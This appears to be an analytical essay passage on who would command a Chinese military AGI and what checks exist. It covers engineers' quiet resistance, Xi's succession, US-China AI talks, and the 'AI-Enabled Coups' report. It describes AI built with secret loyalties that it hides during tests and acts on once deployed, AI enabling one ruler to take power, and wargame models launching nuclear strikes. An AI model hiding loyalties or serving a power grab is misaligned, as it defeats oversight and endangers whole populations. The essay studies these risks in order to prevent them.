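The Party could replace Xu within days because the PLA had many officers who could command a group army. People who can train a leading AI model would be harder to replace. If several of the best researchers at one laboratory refused to work on a military system, the state might need months to find others, and its own project would suffer most.

But engineers lack some advantages that Xu had. They command no troops, and officials can withhold their passports. An open refusal would make them easy to identify, so they would do better to work slowly, exaggerate technical problems or avoid promotion to the secret project. Their managers can also cite technical problems instead of refusing openly. When DeepSeek reportedly went back to Nvidia's chips after trying Huawei's, it could point to failed training runs, which was much safer than objecting to the policy.

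This quiet resistance can delay a leader who wants something difficult, but it gives him no reason to reconsider, because he may never learn that anyone objected. No public record shows a Chinese AI company refusing a direct order from the Party's top leaders, so it is uncertain how much resistance there would be.

### The congress of 2027

A leader who knows he will soon hand over power has to think about how his successor might use it. His officials also have reason to avoid acts the next leader might punish. Both pressures are weak in China now because Xi has not named a successor.

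Manoj Kewalramani, in RSIS's *What Zhang Youxia’s Purge Could Mean for China’s 21st Party Congress* (2026), thinks a fourth term for Xi is plausible but considers alternatives. Xi could stay and groom a successor as vice-president, retire from the Standing Committee but keep a paramount role, or give up the Party leadership and keep only the chairmanship of the Central Military Commission. In most of these cases he would still control the army.

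Kewalramani argues that the purge has already changed this contest. Zhang Youxia could have questioned Xi's choice of successor or given other dissatisfied leaders someone to gather around. The younger generals who replace him will be much less able to do either. But like Christensen, Kewalramani worries that they may also tell Xi less.

A new CMC is due in the autumn of 2027, according to NPR's *China's military promotes 2 new generals after anti-corruption purge thins ranks* (2026). Until Xi fills the vacant seats, his health is a serious weakness in the system. If he died suddenly, Zhang Shengmin would be the only member left on the commission, and the Party's civilian leaders would have to agree quickly on a new chairman. If the PLA held a powerful AI system at that moment, they would also be choosing who commanded it, and the soldiers guarding it would be watching.

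### Pressure from abroad

Foreign governments can affect how powerful a Chinese AGI project becomes, but they have much less influence over who commands it. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen team, said American laboratories had ten to a hundred times as much computing power as Chinese ones. The figure appears in the introduction to an English translation of Rong and Hu's *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2025), an article from the PLA's newspaper. A gap of that size would slow any Chinese project, including a secret one.

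Even if foreign chip controls weaken a Chinese AGI project, they may strengthen its commander's position at home, because scarcity gives the state a reason to ration chips.

In September 2026, after Xi met President Donald Trump, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). If a Chinese system broke into foreign computers without orders, Washington could use the channel to ask quickly whether Beijing had intended it. Chinese officials would have to investigate in order to answer, and Xi might learn something his own generals had kept from him. But such talks do not by themselves let either side inspect the other's laboratories, and they don't stop either leader from using AI on his own people.

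### A ruler who needs fewer people

Xu's refusal did not stop Deng, but Deng still needed other officers and thousands of soldiers to agree. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, that advanced AI could remove this need. Rulers and plotters have always depended on people who might refuse, leak the plan or change sides. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, and obeyed only one person, that person could act without anyone else's support.

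Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A head of government or a military leader could openly replace staff with AI loyal to him. The people who build AI could give it a secret loyalty to themselves, which it would conceal during tests and act on once an army had deployed it. Or a small group could keep exclusive access to systems far better than any human at planning, hacking and designing weapons, and use them to gain power step by step.

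Their report is mainly about coups, including coups in established democracies. Xi already commands China's army, so in his case the argument applies to what he could do with the power he has. If machines had made up most of the force the 38th sent to Beijing, there would have been no commander to persuade, no commissar to telephone and few soldiers who might have hesitated in front of a crowd, and the leaders might not have waited two weeks.

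The effect could begin long before AGI, because a ruler could use much weaker AI to search officers' messages for signs of reluctance and transfer any who showed them before he gave the order. Such AI might also ease the Party's long-standing problem with bad information, since it could compare contracts, bank records and test results and catch some of what commissars and inspectors have covered up.

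Rulers also depend on people for money. Paltiel points out that emperors needed a civil service to collect their taxes, which gave civilians leverage over the army. In 1913 the general Yuan Shikai obtained a large foreign loan, and the loan and his troops together freed him from any dependence on the new republic's constitution. An AI that could run much of an economy might similarly free a ruler from dependence on taxpayers and officials.

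A leader who replaced his generals with AI would still depend on people, because an AI system does not maintain itself, at least at first. Engineers would have to run the data centres, repair faults, defend the system against foreign hackers and train the next version. He would rely less on soldiers, whom he could dismiss, and more on a small number of engineers he might not be able to do without. The secret loyalties that Davidson and colleagues fear would deepen this dependence, because he would have to trust the builders' word that the system obeyed him and not them. Xi has already had trouble finding out whether his missile silos worked.

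The strength of this reply depends on how long the engineers remain necessary. An AGI could presumably do much of their work itself. A ruler worried about unrest at home could also keep using an old version that needed little attention, since he would need new versions mainly to keep up with foreign rivals. And a few hundred engineers are easier to watch than two million soldiers. The ruler's new dependence on the engineers is therefore real but probably temporary. They would have the most influence in the early years, when the system was already valuable but could not yet replace them.

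Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers test systems for hidden loyalties, that several parties share access to the most capable ones, and that governments buy AI for critical purposes from more than one supplier. In China the chairman would have to accept such limits voluntarily. Other Party leaders would have a strong interest in these limits, since they would be the first people threatened if one man had exclusive access. The rule that both the CMC and the Standing Committee must approve a nuclear launch is a precedent, though it too might not bind a chairman who insisted.

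### What PLA authors write about AGI

The PLA's newspaper published Rong and Hu's article on 21 January 2025. Both authors work at the PLA's National Defense University, and Hu designed the army's first large computer wargaming system. They give the full Chinese term once and then use the English abbreviation "AGI", so they clearly mean more than a general-purpose product.

Rong and Hu expect AGI to change war more than mechanisation or computers did, but much of their article is about losing control of it. They ask whether commanders could let AGI decide when to fire. If humans keep that authority, the weapons will be slower and deter an enemy less, but if they give it up, machines will decide who lives and dies. Rong and Hu mention an American study in which language models playing a wargame suddenly launched nuclear attacks. They also repeat the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's remark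 that he knows of no case where a less intelligent thing controlled a more intelligent one. They conclude that AI must stay under human control and be "aligned" with human values.

The article never specifies which humans it means. It does not mention the Party's absolute leadership, although PLA writers invoke that principle constantly and a weapon that chose its own targets would seem to challenge it. The point may have seemed too obvious to state. It may also have been difficult to address, because a system that followed the chairman's orders perfectly would satisfy the principle better than any general, but one with its own judgement would break it in a way that no commissar could correct.

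The article ran in an army newspaper whose editors check its political line, so the army evidently allows its experts to say in public that it might lose control of such weapons. But a single article on page seven is not policy, and its English translator found no visible follow-up. Later PLA writing turned to practical matters such as buying and using DeepSeek's models. Fear of losing control could still restrain a commander more than any official body does, because it gives him a selfish reason to go slowly.

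### The same order under objective control

A politically neutral army also obeys its lawful head, and an American or British government could have replaced a commander like Xu just as quickly. It would therefore be unfair to compare him with an imaginary Western general who refuses bad orders.

The difference lies outside the army. Paltiel draws on the English jurist A. V. Dicey, who held that a soldier remains subject to ordinary law. Following orders does not protect him from legal consequences, and civilian courts decide how far military authority extends. In such a system, a commander in Xu's position could ask whether the order was lawful and expect an answer from judges outside his chain of command. Legislators could refuse funding, and reporters could publish his words the next day instead of 36 years later.

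These checks have also failed, particularly when a project was secret. Most members of the US Congress voted money for the Manhattan Project without knowing what it was for. Like the Chinese system, these checks also depend on people. A court has no troops, so it relies on officials and soldiers to respect its rulings. Davidson and colleagues worry about democracies too, because if AI systems that obeyed only the president replaced those people, a ruling against him might have no effect.

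Democracies could require military AI to refuse unlawful orders, and an independent court could settle disputes about what the law means. A Chinese developer could write the same rule into a model, but the Party leads the courts that would interpret it.
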